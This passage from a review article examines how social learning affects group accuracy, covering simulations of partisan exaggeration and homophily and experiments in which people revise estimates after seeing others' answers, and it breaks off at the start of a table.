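In the baseline, the error stops growing because partisans give some trust to independents, whose estimates the partisans cannot shift. Suppose a typical partisan has k co-partisan contacts and m independent contacts, and the independents are right. The partisans' bias settles at the level where the pull of the independents balances the new exaggeration:

bias = 2kβ/m

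If partisans have as many co-partisan contacts as independent ones, the bias is 11 points. They overrate their own candidate by 11 points and underrate the rival by 11, which shifts their comparison of the two by 22 points. In the main example, B's supporters misjudged each candidate by about 40 points. The formula gives that result only if they had nearly four co-partisan contacts for every independent one, far more than expected when each group is a third of the electorate.

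When Lee and Hsiao raised the independents' share from one-sixth to one-half, the average rate of correct voting rose from 55 to 75 per cent and varied half as much between runs. They suggest that the expected bias shrinks in proportion to the partisans' share of the population, which would cut it by 40 per cent. The formula implies a much larger fall, from 27.5 points to 5.5, because adding independents also reduces the number of co-partisans. Some of the rise in correct voting comes simply from having more independents, who vote correctly more often than supporters of the weaker candidate, so the average would be higher even if nobody's vote changed.

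Voters' positions in the network matter for a similar reason. An independent hub raises m for many partisans at once, while a partisan hub raises k. Lee and Hsiao found correct voting rates of 80 to 100 per cent with independents at the centre and 60 to 80 per cent with partisans there. With random placement, they report 75 to 95 per cent in this comparison but 50 to 80 per cent in their main analysis of quality gaps. If the lower range is right, putting partisans at the centre did no harm compared with random placement.

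Independents no longer anchor partisans if the partisans stop listening to them. When Lee and Hsiao set partisans' trust in independents to zero, the independents stayed accurate but the partisans drifted without limit. When they instead let independents give partisans a trust weight of 0.3, the independents drifted too.

### Why middling contests go worst

Across 2,000 simulations, the rate of correct voting was lowest, at 50 per cent, when the candidates' qualities differed by 20 to 30 points. It was 60 per cent for nearly equal candidates and 80 per cent for the largest gaps. Lee and Hsiao conclude that competitive elections with meaningful differences between the candidates are the most vulnerable to collective error.

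Part of this pattern comes from the definition of a correct vote. B's supporters gain their bonus if B wins and lose it if A wins, so their vote for B counts as correct whenever A's lead in quality is less than twice their bonus. For a partisan with an average bonus, that means any lead below 11 points. The same partisan overrates B relative to A by about 22 points, so keeps voting for B until A's lead reaches about 33. These votes are mistaken when the lead is between 11 and 33 points, which is close to where the simulations found the minimum.

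This also weakens the finding that partisans sometimes beat independents at identifying the better candidate when the gap is small. If A leads by one point, every supporter of B is counted as correct for choosing B, even though B is the worse candidate.

Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with the simulation's rules. When the candidates are nearly equal, almost all partisans should count as correct and independents should be right about half the time, which gives an overall rate of around 80 per cent rather than the published 60. The paper also reports results for quality gaps above 60 points, which are impossible when qualities range from 20 to 80. The location of the minimum makes sense, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

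Lee and Hsiao also argue that a few extreme partisans can mislead a whole community. To test this, they drew bonuses from a distribution in which most are small and a few are very large, then made the large ones more common. Supporters of the weaker candidate went from voting nearly perfectly to making systematic errors. But the average bonus also rose, from 2.5 points in the mildest setting to 10 in the most extreme. Under the averaging rule, one partisan who adds 50 points does as much harm as ten equally connected partisans who add 5 each, so a test of extremism would have to hold the average bonus fixed.

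### What depends on the fixed rules

The simulated partisans never choose a strategy, although Lee and Hsiao call the exaggeration strategic. The partisans add the same bonus in every round, and their listeners' trust never changes. Lee and Hsiao acknowledge this limitation and leave adaptive behaviour to future work.

The most important fixed rule is that partisans accept allies' reports without adjusting for exaggeration. Every voter knows every other voter's party, so a partisan who also knew that allies exaggerate by 5.5 points on average could subtract that from each report, which would remove most of the drift. Voters also don't doubt a rating of 500, although true quality never exceeds 80. They receive no evidence after the start, so no debate or news story corrects their estimates during 500 rounds of talk.

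The benefit of independents also comes partly from the simulation's assumptions, which make them honest and give partisan claims no weight in their judgments. Lee and Hsiao recommend that social media platforms give independents more prominence. That advice would be harder to follow in practice because partisans could pose as independents.

There is some evidence that people listen credulously. As the previous section described, participants in Pogorelskiy and Shum's experiments took slanted news at face value. In the same experiments, sharing news improved group decisions when the media were unbiased, so the harm came from the slant and not from sharing itself.

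### Honest people who prefer like-minded company

*Homophily*, people's tendency to talk to others who resemble them or already agree with them, can distort the evidence they collect even if everyone is honest and no one exaggerates.

Stein, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Free information disrupts even Bayesian crowds*, simulated 100 truthful agents trying to learn whether A or B is the true state of the world. The true state is always A. Each agent starts with one piece of evidence, which points to A or B and is labelled with the probability that it is right. That probability averages 59 per cent, so about 41 agents start with evidence for B.

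The agents then meet in pairs, and one passes evidence to the other. The chance of choosing a particular partner is proportional to

(1 − difference between the two agents' beliefs)^h

where h measures homophily and runs from 0, which makes all partners equally likely, to 10. The sender passes on up to k pieces of evidence, where k is the *communication capacity*. They choose the most reliable pieces they have and divide them according to their own belief. An agent who thinks A is 30 per cent likely and can send ten pieces sends the best three for A and the best seven for B, if they have that many.

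The receiver updates on each new piece by Bayes' rule and ignores any they already hold. Because everyone passes on labelled evidence instead of blended opinions, this prevents the double counting that was a problem in the star network. It does not prevent selection, because an unlucky agent whose first evidence pointed to B tends to meet others who lean towards B, and they mostly hold and send evidence for B.

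Greater capacity can make this worse because it moves beliefs faster. Suppose an unlucky agent has one piece of average evidence for B and so gives A a 41 per cent chance. With h at 10, this agent is seven times as likely to choose a given partner who shares that belief as one who gives A a 59 per cent chance. One more piece of average evidence for B lowers the agent's belief in A to 33 per cent and raises its preference for a like-minded partner over the one at 59 per cent to about 21 to 1. If the agent instead received five more pieces at once, its belief would fall to 10 per cent and the preference would rise to about 800 to 1. An agent who receives evidence a little at a time has more chances to meet someone from the other side before its belief falls that far.

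The agents' errors start out independent but become correlated, because members of the same camp end up holding much of the same evidence.

Stein and colleagues ran the model 70,000 times and measured how much of the possible improvement in belief each agent achieved. Agents did best with high capacity and low homophily, when the whole group converged on the truth. With high capacity and high homophily, the group split into two opposed camps. Low capacity gave middling results regardless of homophily.

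In the regressions, an increase of one standard deviation in capacity raised the average gain of agents who started out wrong by 0.17 standard deviations when homophily was average, while the same increase in homophily lowered it by 0.47. The two settings also interacted, with a coefficient of −0.17. These figures imply that extra capacity stops helping these agents when homophily is about one standard deviation above average, and harms them beyond that. For the whole population, the turning point is about 1.4 standard deviations above average.

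Even in the worst conditions, sharing evidence benefited the population on average. Stein and colleagues state that the loss is relative to what the agents could have gained under other conditions. They did not find that the crowd would have done better without sharing evidence, though the word "disrupts" in their title might suggest it.

The title's other claim, that this happens even to Bayesians, also needs qualifying. The agents apply Bayes' rule correctly to each piece of evidence, but they treat it as if it had reached them by chance. A full Bayesian would consider how the evidence was selected. Someone who knows that their friends mostly lean towards B should expect to hear mostly evidence for B, whatever the truth, and should discount it. The result does not show that ideal reasoners would be misled, but it is still relevant to real people, who may well fail to discount such evidence.

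The pattern mostly held when agents could broadcast to several others at once, shared only evidence that supported their own view, or were more likely to reject information from outside their group. It became weaker when the evidence was typically more reliable, because fewer agents started out wrong and stable groups of mistaken agents formed less easily.

### When similar friends are more useful

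In Stein and colleagues' model, the right answer is the same for everyone, so a like-minded partner has no special advantage as a source. Such a partner does have an advantage when people are deciding what would suit them. Aybas and Jackson (2026), in *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily*, model people who choose between a safe option, such as a minimum-wage job, and a risky one, such as university. They learn by seeing what their friends in the previous generation chose and whether it worked out.

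A student learns more from a friend who faces similar costs, because a wealthy friend's success at university is weak evidence that the expense would be worthwhile for a poorer student. But if none of a poorer student's friends has tried university, the student learns nothing about it directly, and the group may keep avoiding an option that would benefit its members. Aybas and Jackson find that homophily, the tendency to befriend similar people, hampers learning when people have few friends and improves it when they have enough. With more friends, someone is likely to have tried the risky option, and similarity makes that person's experience more useful.

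They also note that Lobel and Sadler found the opposite in a model where people's choices do not affect the available information. In that model, homophily was more useful in sparse networks. The effect of homophily on accuracy therefore varies. It is most clearly harmful in cases like Stein and colleagues', where people seek a common fact and choose their company based on opinion.

### Talking before a vote

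In *How Communication Can Make Voters Choose Less Well*, Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2018) isolated the effect of communication on a vote by comparing each simulated voter with a "shadow" who received exactly the same evidence from the world but never talked to anyone.

The voters had to decide whether a claim was true. In each of 50 time steps, they might receive evidence from the world, which was right 55, 66 or 75 per cent of the time, and might hear from their contacts. Voters who were more than 80 per cent sure either way asserted that the claim was true or false, without sharing their evidence, and the others stayed silent. Listeners treated each assertion as new, independent evidence.

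Talking made individual voters more accurate but made the majority less accurate. With the weakest evidence, the majority of the talking voters was right almost 20 percentage points less often than the majority of their shadows, who did not talk, even in the largest groups, of 100 members. The loss was smaller when voters got more of their information from the world and less from one another. The results were similar whether voters tried to judge how reliable their sources were or assumed that every source was right 66 per cent of the time.

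Voters' assumption that every source is right 66 per cent of the time helps explain why weak evidence is so dangerous. A voter who has received three more reports for one side than for the other is 88 per cent sure, and speaks up. If reports are in fact right only 55 per cent of the time, that voter is right only about 65 per cent of the time. The first people to speak are then much too confident, and their contacts count what they say as new evidence. If reports are right 75 per cent of the time, the same lead is correct about 96 per cent of the time, so early speakers usually spread the truth.

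In a follow-up with consistent results, *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) measured how far each person's degree of belief was from the truth. They found that belonging to a network helped when evidence was good and hurt when it was poor. Network size had little effect on accuracy, but larger networks more often contained both people who were almost certain the claim was true and people almost certain it was false.

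Such splits appeared even among simulated people who trusted all sources equally, belonged to no party and did not choose like-minded company. Neighbouring people happened to receive slightly different evidence, and they then reinforced one another. Choosing like-minded company (homophily) can deepen these splits.

Communication can also harm a vote outside a simulation. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016) studied groups whose members all wanted the right outcome, but only some members had evidence and could recommend a policy to the others. In both theory and experiment, these recommendations could make the majority vote less efficient, depending on the network's structure.

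### What simulations can establish

A simulation can refute a general claim by showing that a set of rules is sufficient to produce an outcome. Hahn and colleagues' simulated voters formed opposing camps without wishful thinking or selective reading, which counts against the view that camps can form only in those ways. The simulation also isolates the effect of communication better than any real election could, because its silent voters differ from the talking ones only in not talking.

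Running a model many times averages out chance differences between runs, but it does not correct a mistaken rule in the model. In all 70,000 of Stein and colleagues' runs, agents took evidence at face value. If real people discount what like-minded friends tell them, another 70,000 runs would contain the same error. Stein and colleagues call their work a "computationally aided thought experiment", which seems right.

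A simulation can't show how large an effect is in a real electorate unless its settings come from measurements. Lee and Hsiao chose the size of the bonus, the trust weights and the 500 rounds, and each of these affects how far their voters go wrong. Results for 100 or 1,000 voters also don't establish what happens as a population grows without limit. Establishing that requires a theorem such as Pivato's.

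When a simulation's result doesn't match the published equations, as with the drift in the all-partisan run, other researchers need the code to find out why. Stein and colleagues have released their code. A catalogue of agent-based models lists no code for the journal version of the voting study by Hahn, von Sydow and Merdes (2019).

Some of the rules can be tested directly. Lee and Hsiao's runaway error occurs only if people add a new exaggeration each time they pass on a rating and their allies never allow for it. An experimenter could pass a rating along a chain of partisans and record how much each one adds and how much the next one subtracts.

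## Experiments in which people see one another's estimates

The simulated voters in the previous section followed rules that researchers had written. In these experiments, real people answer a factual question alone, learn something about others' answers, and may then revise their own. No one gains by misleading others, so any harm comes from sharing the answers.

### Estimates that grow more alike

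In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders in 2006. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual estimates for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. They earned money for estimates within 40 per cent of the truth, and more for closer ones.

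In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, students' estimates converged sharply when they saw other people's answers, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students also gained more confidence than when they did not see others' answers. The researchers conclude that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

"Undermine" is too strong a word for the effect on accuracy. The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average. Becker's doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), makes this point and cites Farrell's reanalysis of the Zurich data, which confirmed it.

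The estimates did become more misleading to an outsider. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each group's 12 estimates and gave the group a score from 6, if the truth lay between the two middle estimates, down to 0, if it lay outside the whole range. Seeing one another's estimates lowered the score by about one point. A government that consulted such a group might mistake its close agreement for precision, although the truth could lie near the edge of the range or beyond it. This is a danger mainly for someone who doesn't know that the advisers have seen one another's answers.

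### Why the choice of average matters

Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's error with the *geometric mean*, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the estimates and converting the result back, because the estimates were heavily skewed, with many low guesses and a few enormous ones. Such skew seems to be typical of these questions. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, first estimates for 84 per cent of 32 questions were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve.

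The table gives three averages of the Zurich students' first estimates.

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
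| Rapes in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

Whether averaging improved on this group's individual first estimates depended on the type of average. The ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate in 21 per cent of cases, while the mean taken on a logarithmic scale was closer in 77 per cent.

Whether exchange improves the group's estimate can also depend on which average is used. Suppose the true value is 200 and five people guess 50, 100, 100, 200 and 3,200. Everyone then sees the mean, 730, and moves a quarter of the way towards it. The mean stays at 730. The median rises from 100 to about 258, which is closer to the truth, while the geometric mean rises from exactly 200 to about 416, which is further from it.

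The best measure depends on the purpose. The mean suits a decision in which the harm from an error depends on its size in the original units, and the geometric mean suits one in which half the true value and double the true value are equally bad. The median is unaffected by how extreme the extreme guesses are. But a researcher who chooses among them after seeing the data can pick the one that gives a favourable result, and Lorenz and colleagues themselves mention the "ample room" for tuning. Taking logarithms reduces skew but doesn't remove bias. The geometric mean was too low on all six questions, by between 12 and 55 per cent.

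In the Zurich experiment, the students who saw an average saw the ordinary mean, which was far too high and pulled their mostly low estimates up towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues think this explains why the group's error fell slightly, but they warn that the effect might differ for other questions.

### Equal networks and hubs

*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes a larger experiment that also varied the network. In groups of 40, 1,360 people recruited online estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Everyone estimated each quantity three times. In 13 decentralised groups, each person saw the average estimate of four others between rounds. In 13 star networks, one randomly chosen person, the hub, saw the average of the other 39, who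 saw only the hub's estimate. In eight control groups, people saw no one else's estimates.

In the decentralised networks, the spread of the estimates fell by 43 per cent, much as in Zurich, and the typical individual's error fell by 23 per cent. Unlike in Zurich, the group averages also improved, with the error of the mean falling by 10 per cent and that of the median by 12 per cent. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3 per cent and the group averages did not change significantly, so the gains did not come from having a second and third try.

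The star networks did not reliably improve or worsen the group's mean, because the effect depended on the hub's first estimate. The error of the mean fell by 43 per cent when that estimate was on the same side of the mean as the truth, and rose by 19 per cent when it was on the other side. A hub did not need to be accurate to help. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a hub who says 120 is further off than the mean but still pulls it towards 100.

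Becker argues, with support from simulations, that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement as large as the one in the decentralised groups. The type of question may also help explain why the Zurich groups did not improve. Becker and colleagues report each trial's results in standard deviations of people's first estimates. In the seven trials with percentage questions, the error of the mean always fell, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. In the six trials with open-ended questions about counts, calories and prices, it fell by less than 0.04 on average and barely changed in four of them. The Zurich questions were all open-ended. Part of the difference may be an artefact, since a few huge guesses inflate the standard deviation and make any change look smaller. Still, the evidence that exchange improves a group's mean is weaker for open-ended quantities than the overall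 result suggests.

### Why better estimates gained weight

The mean estimate in a decentralised network improved because people with better first estimates revised them less. In the DeGroot model, revising less gives a person more influence. If everyone had responded to others in the same way, the mean should not have changed.

Suppose three people who all talk to one another estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their first estimates are 95, 120 and 130, with a mean of 115. In each round, everyone revises their estimate to a weighted average of all three. The first person gives 90 per cent of the weight to their own current estimate, the others give 50 per cent to theirs, and each person divides the rest equally between the other two. The first person then has five times as much influence as either of the others, and the group eventually agrees on about 103.6. If the person who said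 130 had been the one giving 90 per cent of the weight to their own estimate, the group would have agreed on about 123.6.

Inaccurate people are usually further from their neighbours' average, so they have further to move. Becker and colleagues therefore compared people whose estimates were equally far from their neighbours' average. The less accurate still revised more, with a correlation of 0.25 between error and the size of the revision. In the decentralised networks, the groups in which this pattern was strongest also improved most. In the star networks, the pattern had no detectable effect on improvement, presumably because the hub's influence outweighed it.

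A person's error on one type of question barely predicted their error on another, with average correlations of 0.04 or less, so these accurate people were not general experts. They must have had some sense of when a particular guess was good, and Becker cites earlier findings that confidence tends to go with accuracy. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes that whoever combines the estimates could use the same tendency by taking into account how strongly each person resists the group.

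Whether seeing others' answers helps a group depends on whether its confident members are right. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports laboratory experiments in which people saw limited, anonymous information about others' answers. The group's eventual accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" the question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. A tricky question can seem easy, so people who choose the obvious wrong answer see little reason to change it. Most of the learning came from people who said they were undecided.

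### Do people really average?

Becker and colleagues checked how closely people followed the averaging rule. In more than 80 per cent of revisions, the new estimate lay between the person's old estimate and the neighbours' average, or equalled one of them. In those revisions, people gave their own estimate an average weight of 63 per cent the first time and 74 per cent the second. About 9 per cent of revisions moved away from the neighbours' average, and a similar share overshot it.

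The rise from 63 to 74 per cent departs from the DeGroot model, which holds the weights fixed. More importantly, a revised estimate that falls between two numbers is weak evidence for simple averaging. A careful Bayesian's estimate would usually fall there too, but only a simple averager would double count evidence that neighbours repeat.

*Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) reports experiments designed to distinguish Bayesian learning from averaging. The researchers placed people in networks of seven and gave each a private clue about which of two possibilities was true. Participants then guessed repeatedly, seeing their neighbours' latest guesses each time. The researchers estimated that only about 10 per cent of participants from villages in India behaved like Bayesians, compared with about half of university students in Mexico. The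 others fitted a rule of following the majority of the guesses around them, which is equivalent to averaging when there are only two answers. Double counting therefore seems to be common but not universal, and experiments on students may understate how common it is.

### Skewed estimates and influential people

A review by Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, identifies centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that the network alone does not settle the matter. In their model, one randomly chosen person has extra influence ω, so that

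group estimate = ω × (that person's estimate) + (1 − ω) × (plain average)

They then ask how often this estimate is closer to the truth than the plain average. With log-normal estimates, 50 people and ω at one-third, the influential person usually helps if the crowd tends to guess too high or its guesses are very widely spread. If the crowd guesses too low and its guesses are close together, the plain average is usually closer to the truth.

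Giving a random person more influence can improve the group's estimate, because a few wild guesses can distort a plain average, but the people who make them are seldom the ones given influence. Suppose the truth is 100, 49 people guess exactly 100, and one guesses 5,100. The plain average is 200. In 98 cases out of 100, the influential person is one of the 49, and the group estimate drops to 167.

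In the other two cases, though, the influential person is the one who guessed 5,100, and the group estimate is 1,833. Giving someone extra influence makes the group more likely to be closer to the truth, but in this example it also makes the expected squared error more than six times as large. The 98 per cent figure is therefore little reassurance to a committee that fears rare disasters. The example is consistent with the earlier result that equal weights are best for equally precise signals, because that result concerns squared error. Almaatouq and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking of networks can change with the measure of success.

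They tested their idea by reanalysing four published experiments, including those in Zurich and by Becker and colleagues. The data covered 2,885 people in 99 groups, who answered 54 questions. For each question, they calculated whether a log-normal or a normal distribution fitted the first estimates better. The better the log-normal fit, the more likely a group's mean was to improve after its members exchanged estimates. When the first estimates were closer to log-normal, groups that exchanged estimates had lower errors than groups that did not. They had higher errors when the first estimates were closer to normal.

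The reanalysis is a less direct test of hubs than it may seem. It compares groups that communicated with groups that did not, and treats all those that communicated as centralised, on the grounds that some members always become more influential than others. So it mostly shows when exchange helps, not whether a star does better than an equal network. The percentage questions used by Becker and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the reanalysis, because they produced no systematic skew, yet the decentralised groups improved in all seven trials. The mismatch may arise because the reanalysis combines equal networks with stars, where exchange can do harm.

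How much exchange helps does seem to depend on people's initial estimates. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds (2012)* had reached a similar conclusion from a simulation that reproduced earlier experimental results. It calls the question of whether social influence is good or bad overall "ill-defined" because the answer depends on the crowd's initial accuracy and diversity.

### Showing every estimate or only the average

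*Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) reports an experiment comparing ways to show people one another's estimates. The 216 participants, in groups of 12, answered 42 questions on subjects ranging from marbles in a jar to the population of Tokyo, and revised each answer once. Before revising, they saw either between 1 and 11 of the others' estimates, in ascending or random order, or only the geometric mean of those estimates and the number of estimates it was based on.

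Individual accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three conditions. It tended to improve more when people received more estimates, but most of that benefit came from the first few. The group's median became slightly more accurate when people saw the separate estimates, but not when they saw only the mean.

People followed others' estimates more closely when they saw the mean than when they saw a list. Among those who changed their answers, the average move approached 55 per cent of the distance to a mean based on many estimates, compared with 45 per cent for a sorted list and 38 per cent for an unsorted one. Jayles and colleagues suggest that a list is less persuasive because it shows how much people disagree.

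The small improvement in the group's median had a different cause from the one Becker and colleagues found. People gave more weight to others' estimates when these were higher than their own than when they were lower, especially if they saw the separate estimates. Since people tend to guess too low on questions like these, this shifted the group's estimates upwards, towards the truth. Individual accuracy improved substantially when the others' estimates were higher and hardly at all when they were lower. The same preference for higher numbers would make the group's estimate worse on a quantity that people overestimate.

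A general preference for higher numbers can't easily explain why estimates improved in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. If everyone guesses low, the people with higher guesses are more accurate, and this preference would also make them revise their guesses less, which could improve the group's estimate. But some groups estimated the percentage of people wearing hats and others the percentage not wearing hats. The preference would help with one version and hurt with the other, yet estimates improved on both.

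In several of these experiments, the typical person became more accurate after seeing others' estimates. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six judged proportions over three rounds. The median individual error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange and to 9.8 after the second.

### Discussion in small groups

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, let people discuss their estimates, so they could learn the reasons behind one another's numbers. At a live event, 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is. They then formed groups of five and tried to agree on answers to four of the questions, with one minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

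Averaging all 5,180 first answers reduced error by 52 per cent compared with a single answer. If the errors had been independent and centred on the truth, the reduction would have been nearly 99 per cent. Most of the remaining error was therefore bias or shared error.

Among the 280 groups with complete data, the average of four group answers reached through discussion had 49 per cent less error than the average of all 1,400 members' first answers. Individuals' errors fell by 31 per cent. On questions that nobody had discussed, answering a second time improved the crowd's average by less than 3 per cent.

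Navajas and colleagues found that a single group's answer was no better than the average of its five members' first answers. Discussion had an advantage only when they averaged the answers of several groups. It made answers more similar within each group but more different between groups, so each group's errors were partly independent of the others' and could cancel when averaged. For the same reason, averaging revised answers from people in different groups gave 26 per cent less error than averaging those from whole groups. These gains depended on dividing the 5,180 people into separate groups rather than having them all hold one conversation.

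The groups did more than find a better way to average. Navajas and colleagues tried seven rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member, and the real groups beat all of them. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants most often reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues (2026), in *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, recorded groups' discussions as they made estimates. They first had 500 people discuss questions in online chatrooms, in groups of four. The groups' agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on a standardised scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of their members' first answers. Some groups pooled their initial guesses, while others broke the problem into parts. For example, one group estimated the number of steps inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk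 by imagining a 20-storey building with about 15 steps per floor. That gave 300, which the group lowered to 250, and the true number is 206. Groups that relied more on this method, known as Fermi estimation, tended to be more accurate, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

In a second experiment, Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested whether breaking the problem down caused the improvement. They told 30 groups, chosen at random, to use this method and another 30 to combine their initial guesses. The groups that broke the problem down made smaller errors, and their answers were more accurate than 73 per cent of their members' first guesses, compared with 63 per cent for the other groups. The difference in error was modest (about a quarter of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant, so the method probably explains only part of the benefit of discussion.

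A group that discusses a question also spends longer thinking about it than someone who answers twice, and this extra time might explain the group's improvement. The third experiment helps answer this objection. Half of the 160 participants used the method in groups of four, while the rest used it alone and wrote out their reasoning. Both halves improved, but the individual answers of those who had worked in groups improved by 0.69 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for those who had worked alone.

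### What guessing tasks leave out

The experimenters deliberately removed many features of ordinary persuasion. In Zurich, students sat in separate cubicles and could not argue, claim authority or compete, and they had no reason to mislead anyone. The next section describes experiments that restore some of these features by intentionally distorting reports.

Becker and colleagues also placed people in the network at random, so a hub was no more likely than anyone else to be well informed. Outside the laboratory, people may become hubs because they know a lot, or because they are rich, entertaining or loud. Almaatouq and colleagues expect centralisation to help more consistently when influential people are more accurate than others, and to harm more consistently when they are less accurate. These experiments had no general experts, so nobody could learn from one question whom to trust on the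 next, whereas a hiring committee may discover over the years that one member is a good judge.

The questions are unusual because the organisers can look up exact answers. People can break the number of steps in a monument into floors and steps per floor, but it is less obvious how to break down an applicant's character, and a group might agree on the wrong parts. Voters also disagree about what they want, so some of the differences between them are not errors.

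Finally, participants wrote down a first answer to each question before hearing from anyone else. Their errors could still share a bias, such as a tendency to guess too low, but they had not just read the same article on the subject. Voters have often seen the same information before they discuss an issue. If a false news story has misled most of them in the same way, the average of their neighbours' estimates will repeat the story's error, and the people who revise least may be those who believed the story most firmly.

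## Experiments that distort reports or repeat the same error

Some researchers have deliberately added a shared error, repeated evidence or a biased sender to an experiment. They compare groups with and without the fault to measure how much harm it does.

### Errors that many people read

A mistake can enter a message when someone reads it or when someone posts it. A committee member who misreads a score of 62 as 67 is the only person misled, but a secretary who types 67 into the shared notes misleads everyone who reads them. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters.

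The researchers put 600 people into groups of four and had each person estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. The true temperature stayed fixed at a value between 50 and 250 on a scale without units. A thermometer on the screen showed it correctly every time, but the researchers had told participants that the thermometer might be unreliable. From the second round on, participants also saw the other three members' previous estimates. Participants earned more for closer estimates but received no feedback between rounds.

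In the control groups, people saw one another's estimates unchanged. In a second set of groups, the computer added a random whole number from −5 to 5 to each estimate, drawing a new number for each reader. In a third set, it drew one number for each estimate and added it before posting, so every reader saw the same wrong figure. If x_j is member j's estimate and η is the random number, the average that reader i sees is

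with separate errors: the average of (x_j + η_ij) over the other three members

with posted errors: the average of (x_j + η_j) over the other three members

A separate error depends on both the reader and the sender, so no two readers share one. A posted error depends only on the sender, so everyone who reads the post sees the same error. In a group of four, the first member reads posts by the second, third and fourth, while the second reads posts by the first, third and fourth. Two of the three posted errors each of them sees are the same, so the errors in their averages have a correlation of 2/3. In a group of N people, the correlation is (N − 2)/(N − 1).

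The average that a single reader sees has a variance of about 3.3, whether the errors are separate or posted. When four readers' errors are averaged, the formula for correlated errors gives a variance of 0.83 for separate errors and 2.5 for posted ones. Averaging four readers of posted errors therefore reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.3 independent readers would.

Salahshour and colleagues counted a round as a wrong consensus if the members' estimates were on average within 5 points of the group's mean, but that mean was at least 5 points from the truth.

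| | No added errors | Separate errors | Posted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds in a wrong consensus | 16.2% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| Groups that ever reached one | 53% | 49% | 54% |
| Weight given to others' estimates | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Pairs of members who revised in the same direction | 36% | 43% | 51% |

Groups with posted errors spent more than twice as many rounds in a wrong consensus as groups with separate errors. They were about as likely to reach one, but they stayed in it longer. People followed one another about equally closely in both conditions, moving about half of the way towards the average they saw, but posted errors pulled several members in the same direction at once.

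The control groups' rate fell about midway between the other two and did not differ reliably from the rate with posted errors. So the experiment shows that posted errors are worse than separate ones, but not that they are worse than none. Part of the gap between posted and separate errors may be due to separate errors helping. Groups with separate errors were more likely than control groups to leave a wrong consensus, perhaps because the noise kept people adjusting their estimates.

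The posted errors, which typically averaged about 1.6 points over a group, were also too small to explain the wrong consensus by themselves. People's first estimates, made before they saw anyone else's, were already 14 to 18 points too low on average, probably because the higher readings seemed implausible for a room. The posted errors seem mainly to have kept groups from correcting a bias they already shared. The groups with separate errors happened to start a little closer to the truth, but adjusting for the room's temperature and the group's starting bias reduced the gap in wrong consensus only from 11.7 to 11.0 percentage points.

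Salahshour and colleagues repeated the task with groups of AI agents based on two older language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Posted errors did not consistently do more harm than separate ones. GPT-4o-mini's first estimates were almost always within a point of the thermometer's reading, so its groups had little shared bias that posted errors could preserve.

Posted errors still cancel if enough people post. When everyone in a group of N reads everyone else, the posted errors contribute a variance of 10/N to the group's average, or 0.1 for 100 people. The errors cancel least when many people read the same few posts, as when dozens of newspapers carry one press agency's report.

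### Counting one source several times

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people allow for a common source when they know exactly how it reached them. Participants estimated the number of items in an imaginary container from the signals of four computers, A to D. The signals had independent, unbiased errors, typically half as large as the true number. Some participants saw all four signals. The others saw A's signal and three reports, each the average of A's signal and one other computer's. They first had to pass a quiz that included calculating such reports.

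In one task, the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group of participants saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. A careful participant doubles each of the last three numbers and subtracts 12 to recover the signals 9, 10 and 0, then averages all four signals to get 7.75. Someone who averages the four messages instead gets 9.9, because this double counts A's signal of 12, as the DeGroot model predicts, and gives it 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent.

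The table gives four of the ten tasks.

| True number | Correct answer from the signals | Plain average of the overlapping messages | Median answer, separate signals | Median answer, overlapping messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
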